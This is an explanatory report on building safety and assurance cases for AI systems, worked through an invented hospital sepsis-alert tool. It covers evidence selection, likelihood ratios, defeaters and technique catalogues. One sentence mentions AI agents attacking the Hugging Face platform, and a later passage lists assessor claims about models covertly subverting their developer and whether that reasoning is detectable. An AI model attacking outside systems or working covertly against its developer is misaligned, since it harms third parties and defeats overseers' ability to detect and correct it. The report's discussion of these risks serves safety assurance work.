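# Technique Catalogues and Assurance Cases: Turning AI Evaluation and Explanation Methods into Evidence for Safety Claims

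## What is an assurance case, and where do techniques enter it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers have written such cases for decades in nuclear power, defence and rail, and AI developers and government institutes are now trying to write them for AI systems. A technique catalogue is an organised collection of entries on methods that can produce the evidence, such as benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and feature attribution (estimates of how much each input contributed to an output). The argument comes from safety engineering and the methods come mostly from machine learning and statistics, so a team defending a claim about an AI system needs a way to connect the two.

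The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will do what it is meant to do in a specified use and setting. A security case, for instance, is an assurance case about security properties. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. People who sign a safety case do not promise that no harm will occur. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to apply the method to the most capable general-purpose models, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable, and for what use.

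### A sepsis tool and its claims

An invented example will serve from here on. A hospital wants to use an AI tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The tool reads vital signs and blood results from the electronic record and alerts ward staff when it estimates that a patient's risk has passed a threshold. The hospital's top claim is that the tool is safe to use on adult wards. Under it stand three sub-claims:

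- The miss-rate claim: the tool misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases.
- The patient-group claim: the miss rate stays below 10% in each patient group.
- The override claim: clinicians can recognise and override wrong alerts.

The miss-rate claim does not imply the patient-group claim. Suppose the wards see 1,000 cases of sepsis and the tool misses 80 of them, a rate of 8%. If 100 of the 1,000 cases are in patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, and the tool misses 20 of these, its miss rate is 20% in that group and 6.7% (60 of 900) for everyone else. The patient-group claim does imply the miss-rate claim if the groups cover all patients. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the number of cases in each, so if every group is below 10%, the overall rate is too. The hospital might still keep both claims, because it will have far more cases for testing the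 overall rate than for testing any one group.

### Two notations

Safety engineers usually draw a case as a diagram, and two notations are common. One is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as test or simulation results. The argument is the rule that connects the two, explaining why particular sub-claims or a piece of evidence give a reader grounds to accept a claim.

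Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, divides the same material more finely. A claim is called a goal, and the author breaks it into sub-goals until evidence can support each one directly. The table lists the elements given in Adelard's guide *Goal structuring notation*, with an example of each for the sepsis tool. Adelard's software supports the notation.

| GSN element | Nearest CAE element | In the sepsis tool's case |
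|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | "The tool misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases" |
| Strategy | Argument | Argue over the two ways the tool could harm a patient: a missed case and a wrong alert |
| Solution | Evidence | A reference to the report of a test on the hospital's own records |
| Context | None of its own | The adult wards of this hospital; the definition of sepsis in use; how late an alert may come before it counts as a miss |
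| Assumption | None of its own | Nurses carry the devices that receive the alerts |
| Justification | Part of the argument | A hazard review identified missed cases and wrong alerts as the serious harms |

An assumption in GSN is a proposition that the case relies on but does not support. Writing it down is useful mainly because a reviewer can then challenge it. For example, the case may assume that nurses use the devices, since a low miss rate in the test report does not protect patients if the devices stay in a drawer.

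The argument is the part of an assurance case that writers are most tempted to leave out. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, describes the argument as the link between documented evidence and the claim that the evidence is meant to satisfy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, criticises a published CAE framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument between them. Adelard treats the strategy element as optional where the audience already understands the approach. These positions are compatible because some links between evidence and claims need less explanation than others. A reader can see without help why a training register bears on the claim that staff attended a course.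 It is much less obvious why a set of failed hacking attempts should establish the absence of any novel cyber risk, and the difficulty lies in the argument that was left out.

### Where techniques enter

Neither notation helps the hospital decide what to put in the evidence boxes. SCSC's six-step method for building a case from the top down starts with identifying the goals and stating the basis for them. The next three steps are to identify the strategy, state its basis and elaborate it. The sixth is to identify solutions, which is GSN's word for evidence. By then the author knows exactly what the evidence has to show but still needs to choose a method that could show it, which catalogues are meant to help with.

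The hospital could test the miss-rate claim by running the tool over last year's records and comparing its alerts with the diagnoses that doctors eventually made. It could also run the tool silently on the wards for a few months, hiding the alerts from staff, and ask clinicians to judge afterwards which patients had sepsis. Or it could rely on a benchmark result that the vendor obtained at other hospitals. These methods might well give different miss rates, say 6% from the vendor's data and 13% from the silent run, and the same box in the diagram could hold either report. The override claim is harder still to test. The hospital could interview clinicians to find out whether they feel able to overrule the tool. It could use a log of past overrides to find out how often they did so, but not how often they should have. A simulated shift with planted wrong alerts would test the claim more directly,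 though clinicians might behave differently on a real shift.

A technique is a method that produces an artefact usable as evidence. The silent run is a technique, and its evidential artefact is a dated report giving the number of cases, the number missed, the version of the tool and the wards covered. A case should cite the artefact as well as the technique, because "the vendor carried out red teaming" gives a reviewer nothing to check, and because the same technique run on a children's ward would produce a report with little relevance to adults. There are separate tests for whether an artefact is good enough to support the claim.

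A technique catalogue describes the uses and limits of each technique it lists. Catalogues commonly group techniques under broad assurance goals such as fairness, safety or transparency, as the Alan Turing Institute's does. Safety engineers' other reusable aids are organised differently. Lee and colleagues distinguish templates, which are blueprints for a whole case, from patterns, which are fragments of reasoning that an author can use in many cases. Both mainly let an author reuse an argument. Lee and colleagues also sort evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based and operational. These families narrow the search, but a record review, a silent run and a simulated shift could all count as empirical, so the hospital would still have to choose among them.

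Filing techniques by goal makes it easy to confuse a principle with a technique that measures something related to it. "Outcomes should be fair" is a principle, and nobody can test it as it stands. Computing the miss rate separately for each patient group is a technique, and it yields a table of numbers. To connect the two, the hospital has to write a claim, such as the patient-group claim, that commits it to a definition of fairness and a threshold. Different definitions can give different answers. Suppose two groups of patients each have a miss rate of 8%, but one alert in three is correct for the first group and only one in ten for the second, perhaps because sepsis is rarer there. The tool treats the groups alike if fairness is judged by missed cases, but not if it is judged by the burden of needless blood tests and antibiotics. A hospital that picks a fairness technique before writing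 the claim ends up adopting whichever definition that technique measures.

### From reactors to ethical principles

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The defence sector also adopted it, and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, quoted the standard in 2024. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) reports six decades of accepted use, most notably in nuclear power, defence and the automotive industry, and AISI adds civil aviation, petrochemicals, rail and healthcare. Safety cases are part of what safety engineers call goal-setting regulation. The regulator sets the safety goal and the operator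 has to argue that it has met it, rather than follow prescribed methods for building a reactor or a signalling system. This gives the operator flexibility, but also makes it responsible for finding suitable evidence.

That job was easier in older industries than it is for AI. Lee and colleagues point out that classical cases relied on systems built to a specification, in which the same input gave the same output and engineers could list hazards with established methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Developers of large AI models discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. Evaluators often lack a settled right answer to compare with, and an application's owner may depend on a model that another company updates without notice. If the sepsis tool ran on a vendor's general-purpose model, it could have all of these problems,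 including the lack of a settled answer, since clinicians disagree over some sepsis diagnoses.

Assurance cases now also address ethics as well as physical harm. Lee and colleagues cite work by Porter and colleagues that replaces "acceptably safe" at the top of the case with ethical principles such as fairness and transparency. This widens the range of techniques a team might need, since fault tree analysis, for example, is of little use in showing that a hospital treats patients fairly.

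### Who asks for AI safety cases now

Much of the current demand for assurance cases comes from AI companies themselves. In August 2024 AISI noted that two developers had included something similar in their plans for highly capable models: Anthropic under the name "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind as a safety case checked by a red team. OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it stated that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI added that this documentation would ideally be a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that developers could yet make these cases as rigorous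 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines are fairly specific about who is responsible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes a review in which several senior managers can each veto the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude the deployment of a finished model, inside or outside the company. Most earlier work on frontier AI focused on deployment instead. Feakins and colleagues criticise it for building a justification at that point, when a safety case in other industries accompanies a system from first design to decommissioning. They warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A case that managers must accept before training continues can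 at least still influence the decision.

By 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to the public. It has also brought in four outside assessors to complement its cases. According to a commentary by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

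- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion (covert work against the developer's intentions).
- Subversion does not appear even under strong evaluations and red teaming.
- No model has tried it while at work inside OpenAI.
- If a model did try it, an observer could detect the reasoning that led there.

Each of these claims is either true or false, and they leave Apollo with the same problem as the hospital. Unlike the claim about evaluations and red teaming, the claim about detectable reasoning includes no techniques. It concerns what would happen if a model did plot against its developer, so an absence of alarms in the logs cannot establish it on its own.

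Governments have been more cautious. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), published on 12 October, states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for frontier developers and wants to help shape best practice that could later inform formal standards. Developers do face some legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it named California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as requirements to align with. Its announcement covers risk assessment, model reporting and incident response but does not mention safety cases.

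One reason for caution is that nobody has yet shown how to write a complete safety case for frontier AI. In February 2025 AISI said it could not yet write full and correct ones. Some of the open problems it lists concern the argument, such as how to specify the top claim and which notation works best. Others concern techniques: how far evaluation results generalise, how much a safety case can rely on a test of a model's capabilities, and whether the testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

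## When does a technique's output count as evidence for a claim?

The same test report can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. For example, the vendor's report that the sepsis tool missed 6% of cases may strongly support a claim about the hospitals in the vendor's test. It supports the miss-rate claim for this hospital's wards only to the extent that this hospital is similar to those in the test, and it has almost no bearing on whether clinicians can override wrong alerts.

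### Hawkins and Kelly's three questions

Safety standards have often started by listing what a developer should produce. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives detailed lists of evidence for software at different levels of integrity. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly noted in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers then tend to show that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly find such lists useful but object that they give no reasons for the items. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether the evidence is enough. They argue that evidence is sufficient or insufficient only relative to a specific, explicit claim.

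Aircraft certification is an extreme example. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that a system that has run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. A 10,000-hour test without failures is therefore informative about the next year or so of use, but it is far too short to show that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion hours, the rate that commercial aircraft have to meet. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to establish that.

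Hawkins and Kelly's procedure begins with a claim and the evidence that someone proposes for it. The author of the case then asks:

1. Can this type of evidence support the claim?
2. Can this particular item of evidence support it?
3. Is the item trustworthy enough to do what the author expects of it?

The author moves to the next question after a yes, but after a no must find other evidence or change the argument, and then start again. Often the answer is "not sure", and the author then looks for a backing argument, which explains why the evidence bears on the claim, for instance why data from another system are representative of this one. If none is available, the answer becomes no. Once all three answers are yes, the author writes down why the evidence is sufficient.

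Hawkins and Kelly sort software evidence into four types and describe how each can support each kind of claim. The table gives their assessment for the claim that software always produces a required output.

| Type of evidence | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: running the software | Demonstrate the required output in each test case | The test cases may not trigger every possible output |
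| Analysis: repeatable, systematic examination, including formal proof | Demonstrate that an input always leads to the expected output | It relies on an accurate model and on assumptions about the hardware |
| Review: people's judgement of the design or code | Find errors that would affect the requirement | It is subjective, and cannot directly demonstrate that the software meets the requirement |
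| Field experience: records of operation | Identify errors that occur in use | Use may not have exposed every error, and the setting may have differed |

The entries change with the claim. For the claim that a detailed design correctly captures the requirements from the previous stage, the entries give testing no role. Similarly, interviews with clinicians fail the first question for the override claim because they cannot show that clinicians recognise a wrong alert.

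An item of a suitable type can still be the wrong item. Hawkins and Kelly name four things to check:

- Relevance: did the vendor test the version that the hospital is buying?
- Context and assumptions: did the test assume something about the wards, such as hourly vital signs, that is untrue here?
- Coverage: did the test include enough patients of each kind? With only 15 patients on immune-suppressing drugs, one miss gives a rate of 6.7% and two give 13.3%, so a single patient decides whether the result falls below 10%.
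- Depth: is the evidence at the right level of detail? Integration testing, which ignores the structure of the code, cannot support a claim about that structure.

The question about trust concerns the process that produced the evidence. Hawkins and Kelly borrow from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method in which engineers apply guidewords such as "less" or "as well as" to each part of a process and work out what would follow. "Less", applied to the people running a test, could mean that the testers aren't competent enough. "As well as" could mean that developers test their own software, so the test isn't independent. "Other than", applied to the test cases, could mean that someone has defined the correct output wrongly, so software can pass without doing what it should. If the vendor's own staff saw the tool's alerts before deciding which patients had sepsis, the test could lack independence and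 its correct outputs could be wrong.

An earlier paper from the same department at York, *Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, 2005), addresses similar questions. It bases trustworthiness on the number of faults in the evidence, the level of review, the qualification of any tools and the competence of the staff. It also considers how relevant and independent each item is, which matters mostly when a team combines several. Some faults, such as the paper's example of testing the wrong version, reduce the value of evidence to zero. This is a common risk with AI products because vendors update them often. A report on version 4 has no value as evidence for version 5 until someone argues that the update changed nothing relevant.

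Hawkins and Kelly report "encouraging results" from case studies, but they do not compare people who used the procedure with people who chose evidence without it. For now, the procedure's value depends on its questions being sensible.

### What the test measured and what the case needs

Hawkins and Kelly treat the move from evidence to claim as a single step. Bloomfield and Rushby split it in two as part of Assurance 2.0, their stricter version of the claims, arguments and evidence approach. The artefact first supports a measured claim about what the evidence is, and that claim then supports a useful claim about what the evidence means for the case.

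Their standard example comes from software testing. The measured claim is that the tests reached a specified level of coverage, which is the degree to which they exercised the code. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. Getting from the first claim to the second requires both a theory connecting coverage with reachability and a sideclaim, meaning a condition on which the step depends. Here, the sideclaim could be that the testers measured coverage on the code the machine executes rather than on the source code.

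In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the measured claim a probability of 1 by default, since it should only state what the evidence is. Confidence in the useful claim is then the probability of the useful claim given the measured one, multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim. For example, the hospital might be 90% confident in the miss-rate claim given the vendor's result, provided the vendor's hospitals resemble its own. If it is 70% confident that they do, its confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A probability of 1 for the measured claim is too high when there is reason to suspect the artefact, and the method lets assessors estimate that probability separately. Hawkins and Kelly's question about trust is mostly a check on the measured claim.

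Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two claims with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes and had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes that came back. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald accepted the counts but pointed out that they came only from planes that had survived. The fuselage could therefore take heavy damage, while planes hit badly in the engines had probably not returned. He advised adding armour where the surviving planes had fewer holes.

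A review of last year's hospital records has the same weakness. Suppose the earlier figure of 80 missed cases in 1,000 came from such a review. The measured claim, that the tool missed 8% of recorded cases, is easy to check, and probably nobody will dispute it. But the records include only cases that a doctor diagnosed. If doctors missed another 100 cases, perhaps because the signs were unusual, the tool may well have struggled with them too. If it missed 60 of those, it missed 140 of 1,100 cases, or 12.7%, and the miss-rate claim is false. The hospital and its critics could agree on every number in the report and still disagree about the claim, and recounting the alerts would not settle the disagreement.

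Most disputes about evidence are probably about what a test result means for the claim. People can usually settle what the test found by reading the report or repeating the test, but what the result means for the claim depends on facts outside the test, such as which patients it left out.

### How well does a result discriminate?

Evidence can be weak even when both steps are in order. Its strength depends on how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The vendor's report and a silent run on the hospital's own wards might both get a yes to all three of Hawkins and Kelly's questions, yet one might be much stronger evidence than the other.

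Let C be the useful claim, here that the tool misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases on these wards. Let E be the measured claim, that it missed fewer than 10% in some test. P(E | C) is the probability of that result if C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of getting it anyway if C is false. The likelihood ratio is:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

It tells people how to update their opinion. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, and Bayes' theorem gives:

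odds of C after the result = odds of C before × likelihood ratio

I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the result favours the claim, zero if it is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim. John Maynard Keynes had proposed a different measure in 1921, log [P(C | E) / P(C)], which compares the probability of the claim C after the result E with its probability before.

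Suppose the hospital initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. It thinks a good tool would pass either test with probability 0.95. It also thinks a tool that fails on the hospital's wards would pass the silent run with probability 0.1, but would pass the vendor's test with probability 0.6, because the vendor chose hospitals where the tool does well. After a pass in the vendor's test, the probability of the claim is (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.61. The table compares the two tests, using base-10 logarithms.

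| | Vendor's test | Silent run |
|---|---|---|
| P(pass if claim true) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(pass if claim false) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| Good's measure | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the claim after a pass | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Keynes's measure | 0.09 | 0.26 |

A good tool is equally likely to pass either test, so the difference comes only from how often a bad tool would pass each one. A failure would also change the probability of the claim, lowering it from 0.5 to about 0.05 in the silent run and to 0.11 in the vendor's test.

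The probability of a claim once the result is in doesn't show how much the evidence contributed, because it also depends on what people believed already. If the hospital had started at 0.9, a pass in the vendor's test would have taken it to 0.93, a high probability to which the test contributed almost nothing. Evidence that discriminates well can also leave a claim improbable. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, yet a person who receives one has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. An assurance case therefore needs both evidence that discriminates well and a claim that is probable once the evidence is in.

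The measures do not always agree. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 scores higher on Keynes's measure than evidence that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, but lower on Good's. Keynes's measure also has a ceiling that depends on the starting probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), which scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, and they call this "rather lukewarm". The low score partly reflects the ceiling, since the highest possible value from a start of 0.5 is 0.30. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, as it needs to be in assurance cases. The likelihood ratio is the most convenient measure for choosing between techniques because it leaves out the starting probability, so two doctors who disagree about whether the tool is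 any good can still agree about which test would be better at finding out.

Thinking about P(E | not C) can also show that an observation that seems to support a claim is evidence against it. Good's example is seeing a black raven, when the claim is that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. One world also has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking one is evidence that not all ravens are black.

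*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a more practical example involving a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct. The evidence for the oracle's soundness is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even a little, an oracle that is wrong about the new requirements would have done as well in the old validation as one that is right about them. The likelihood ratio for those requirements is therefore 1, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the team knows more about the oracle and the changes.

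### Looking for defeaters

Estimating P(E | not C) requires thinking of ways the result could have occurred even if the claim were false. Any such explanation is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a silent run in which the tool misses 13% of cases. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a fault in the software that logged the alerts. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, as with the sepsis that no doctor diagnosed. Bloomfield and Rushby use only two kinds and count weak evidence as undercutting.

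Doubts usually start out vague. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a doubt as loose as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of a case (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*). The case's author then either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a specific counterclaim and investigates that in a small case of its own. Until the investigation is complete, the supporting software treats the doubted part, and everything that rests on it up to the top claim, as unsupported.

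The hospital could investigate the undiagnosed cases by asking two clinicians to reread the notes of patients who died or went into intensive care without a diagnosis of sepsis. If they found almost no sepsis, they would have refuted the defeater. The hospital would still do well to keep the record, because the next reviewer will probably have the same doubt. If they found a lot, they would have sustained the defeater, and the hospital would have to correct the miss rate, have the vendor improve the tool, accept the problem as a residual risk if it were small enough, or narrow the claim to sepsis that doctors would have diagnosed anyway. Narrowing the claim would make it fit the evidence, but a tool that catches only those cases does much less to show that the wards are safe, so the higher-level argument that relies on this claim would need repair.

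Finding defeaters is harder than recording them. People who build a case want it to succeed, and Bloomfield and Rushby see searching for defeaters as a protection against that bias. They compare it to searching for hazards in safety engineering. One method is to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. A hospital employee told to argue that the tool is unsafe would look for patients who deteriorated without an alert, which someone defending the tool has little reason to do. The *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) project ran workshops to help identify defeaters.

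Software can do some of the searching. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) have the writers of a case record each statement as an object, a property and an environment. A logic program then looks for gaps and contradictions. Their introductory example is a father deciding whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case includes the claim that Tim has had no accidents, but one testimonial mentions a minor incident on the road. His licence was issued in a different state from the one where he will drive, and nothing in the case covers the car's condition. A logic program like this could detect that the vendor's evidence concerns other hospitals while the claim concerns this one, but a clinician would still have to judge whether the difference matters. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses two case studies to examine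 whether language models can suggest defeaters.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Nobody can verify that from the case alone, since the most important doubts may be ones nobody thought of. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score called a Baconian probability, which gives the number of defeaters (doubts about the argument) that a team has resolved out of the number it has identified. The score does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A team could also improve it by listing trivial doubts and dismissing them, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes that teams record why they included or dismissed each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do to the argument. These records would at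 least let a reviewer see whether the resolved defeaters were serious.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

Hospitals do not have the numbers this arithmetic needs. The 0.6 and 0.1 above are invented, and no register records how often bad sepsis tools pass their vendors' tests. More data would not fully solve the problem, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the tool catches all 20 cases of sepsis in a short silent run. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would do this about 36% of the time, one with a miss rate of 12% about 8% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 30% less than once in a thousand runs. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5 against the tool that misses 12% and about 450 against the tool that misses 30%. To get a single value for P(E | not C), the hospital has to decide how probable each kind of bad tool is.

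Numbers can also look better founded than they are. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate quantitative confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals at low temperatures, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. Calculations for a whole case also have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway studied 12 proposed methods and got implausible results from all of them by altering the examples their inventors had used. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own earlier formulas for general use, partly because these always produced very low confidence in the top claim.

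Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the objection by saying that assessors can use the ideas without the numbers. In 2020 they wrote that in most cases they did not advocate numerical values, and that informal ratings such as low, medium and high were enough to be useful. They now prefer some numerical or qualitative evaluation, but require only that the written justification consider how far the evidence raises confidence in the claim or distinguishes it from alternatives. They still favour using numbers with care over avoiding them, because words can be ambiguous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

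Bloomfield and Rushby also defend people's ability to judge how well evidence supports a claim. In one experiment, psychologists described a politically active woman named Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people were judging which statement the description supported more, and judged this correctly. If so, people may be reasonably good at comparing evidence. The experiment still gives no reason to trust their probability estimates, and people who answer a different question from the one they were asked can mislead a safety review.

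A team can often choose a technique just by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose the hospital knows only that a bad tool would pass the vendor's test 40% to 80% of the time and the silent run 5% to 30% of the time. If a good tool passes either test 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is between 1.2 and 2.4 for the vendor's test and between 3.2 and 19 for the silent run. These ranges do not overlap, so the silent run is the better test whatever the exact values are. If they did overlap, the hospital would still know which probability to investigate further.

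*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, takes a similar position. It says comparative judgements should help people decide about deployment even if the method cannot provide an absolute probability for the top claim, but leaves open whether the numbers are worth the effort of producing them. Few practitioners seem to have tried the method. In a study of 19 that the paper cites, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

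The hospital cannot tell from a ranking whether the best available technique is good enough. If its only options for the miss-rate claim were the vendor's test and staff interviews, it would be right to prefer the test, but a pass would still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 on the original estimates.

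## What catalogues exist, and how do they organise techniques?

No major collection files techniques under specific claims, such as the claim that a tool misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases. A hospital looking for a method to support such a claim has to search under the headings the compilers chose and do some of the matching itself. How much matching it has to do depends on how the catalogue is organised.

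Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 contain some of the older lists of techniques. Among the newer catalogues for AI, the Alan Turing Institute's TEA (Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance) Techniques database is aimed most directly at assurance cases. The University of York has published a Body of Knowledge for people who assure robots and autonomous systems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* and the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, collect tools and case studies. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014) and work by Lee and colleagues classify evidence instead of methods.

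| Collection | Organised by | Easy to find | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Required rigour | How demanding the methods should be for a given system | Why a method supports a particular claim |
| TEA Techniques | Assurance goal | Methods related to fairness, safety and so on | Turning the goal into a claim, and checking that the method fits it |
| York's Body of Knowledge | Life-cycle objective | What a team should decide before choosing a method | The final choice among suitable methods |
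| Nair and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Type of evidence | Kinds of artefact that a case could cite | Which method would produce a good one |
| OECD catalogue | Tool | Software, guidelines and training | Whether the tool works |
| DSIT portfolio | Case study | What other organisations have done | Whether it would work elsewhere |

### By required rigour

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly, such as a valve closing when the pressure is too high. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and SIL 4 allows one every 100 million to 1 billion hours.

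Part 3 of the standard covers software. Its annexes contain tables of techniques for each development task, with a recommendation for each level. Part 7 gives the aim of each technique, a short description and further reading. Three rows illustrate the format:

| Technique and task | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing, when testing software modules | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
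| Formal methods, when specifying safety requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| AI for correcting faults, when designing the architecture | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The row on AI applies only to software that corrects faults while the system is running, not to machine learning in general. The tables offer little guidance on how to test a trained model.

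Developers can depart from the recommendations, but to omit a highly recommended technique they must explain why during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. The dispute between prescribed and argued evidence is therefore partly about whether people must justify leaving a technique out, as the tables require, or relying on one, as Hawkins and Kelly's procedure requires.

A prescribed list lets a developer plan and cost the work before starting, and lets an assessor check two products against the same requirements. Nair and colleagues note that a supplier who misunderstands what evidence a certifier needs may fail to record important details during development, and that reconstructing them afterwards is expensive and laborious. The certifier may also struggle to gain confidence in the system if the two sides did not agree the requirements beforehand. A list reduces these risks but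 does not remove them. Nair and colleagues also note that safety standards are very large, open to interpretation, and often deliberately vague about how much evidence is adequate.

The argument against prescription is that an integrity level reflects how much depends on a function, which gives little guidance on what would establish a given claim. Engineers who claim that SIL 3 software responds within a second, and that it never opens two particular valves together, would consult the same tables for both claims, although a timing test is relevant only to the first. The tables also do not give the amount by which each technique lowers the failure rate, so an engineer who has followed every recommendation still needs another reason to believe that the software fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. The 2010 edition partly addresses this problem with an annex that links techniques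 to properties, such as the completeness of a specification, and grades how rigorously each technique can establish them.

The argued approach probably suits AI better at present, because a good table summarises long experience with its techniques, and nobody has that experience with methods for testing large models. But argued evidence relies more on the author's skill and honesty, since a fluent author can make a poor test sound sufficient. A regulator could combine the approaches by prescribing a minimum set of tests and requiring an argument for why they are enough.

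ISO and IEC began to adapt functional safety to AI in *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). This technical report provides information rather than requirements and sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, developers can apply existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards can't be fully applied, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the required properties. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also distinguishes four kinds of AI by their relation to safety: AI used inside a safety function, AI used only to help develop one, AI that can affect safety indirectly, and AI isolated from the safety function.

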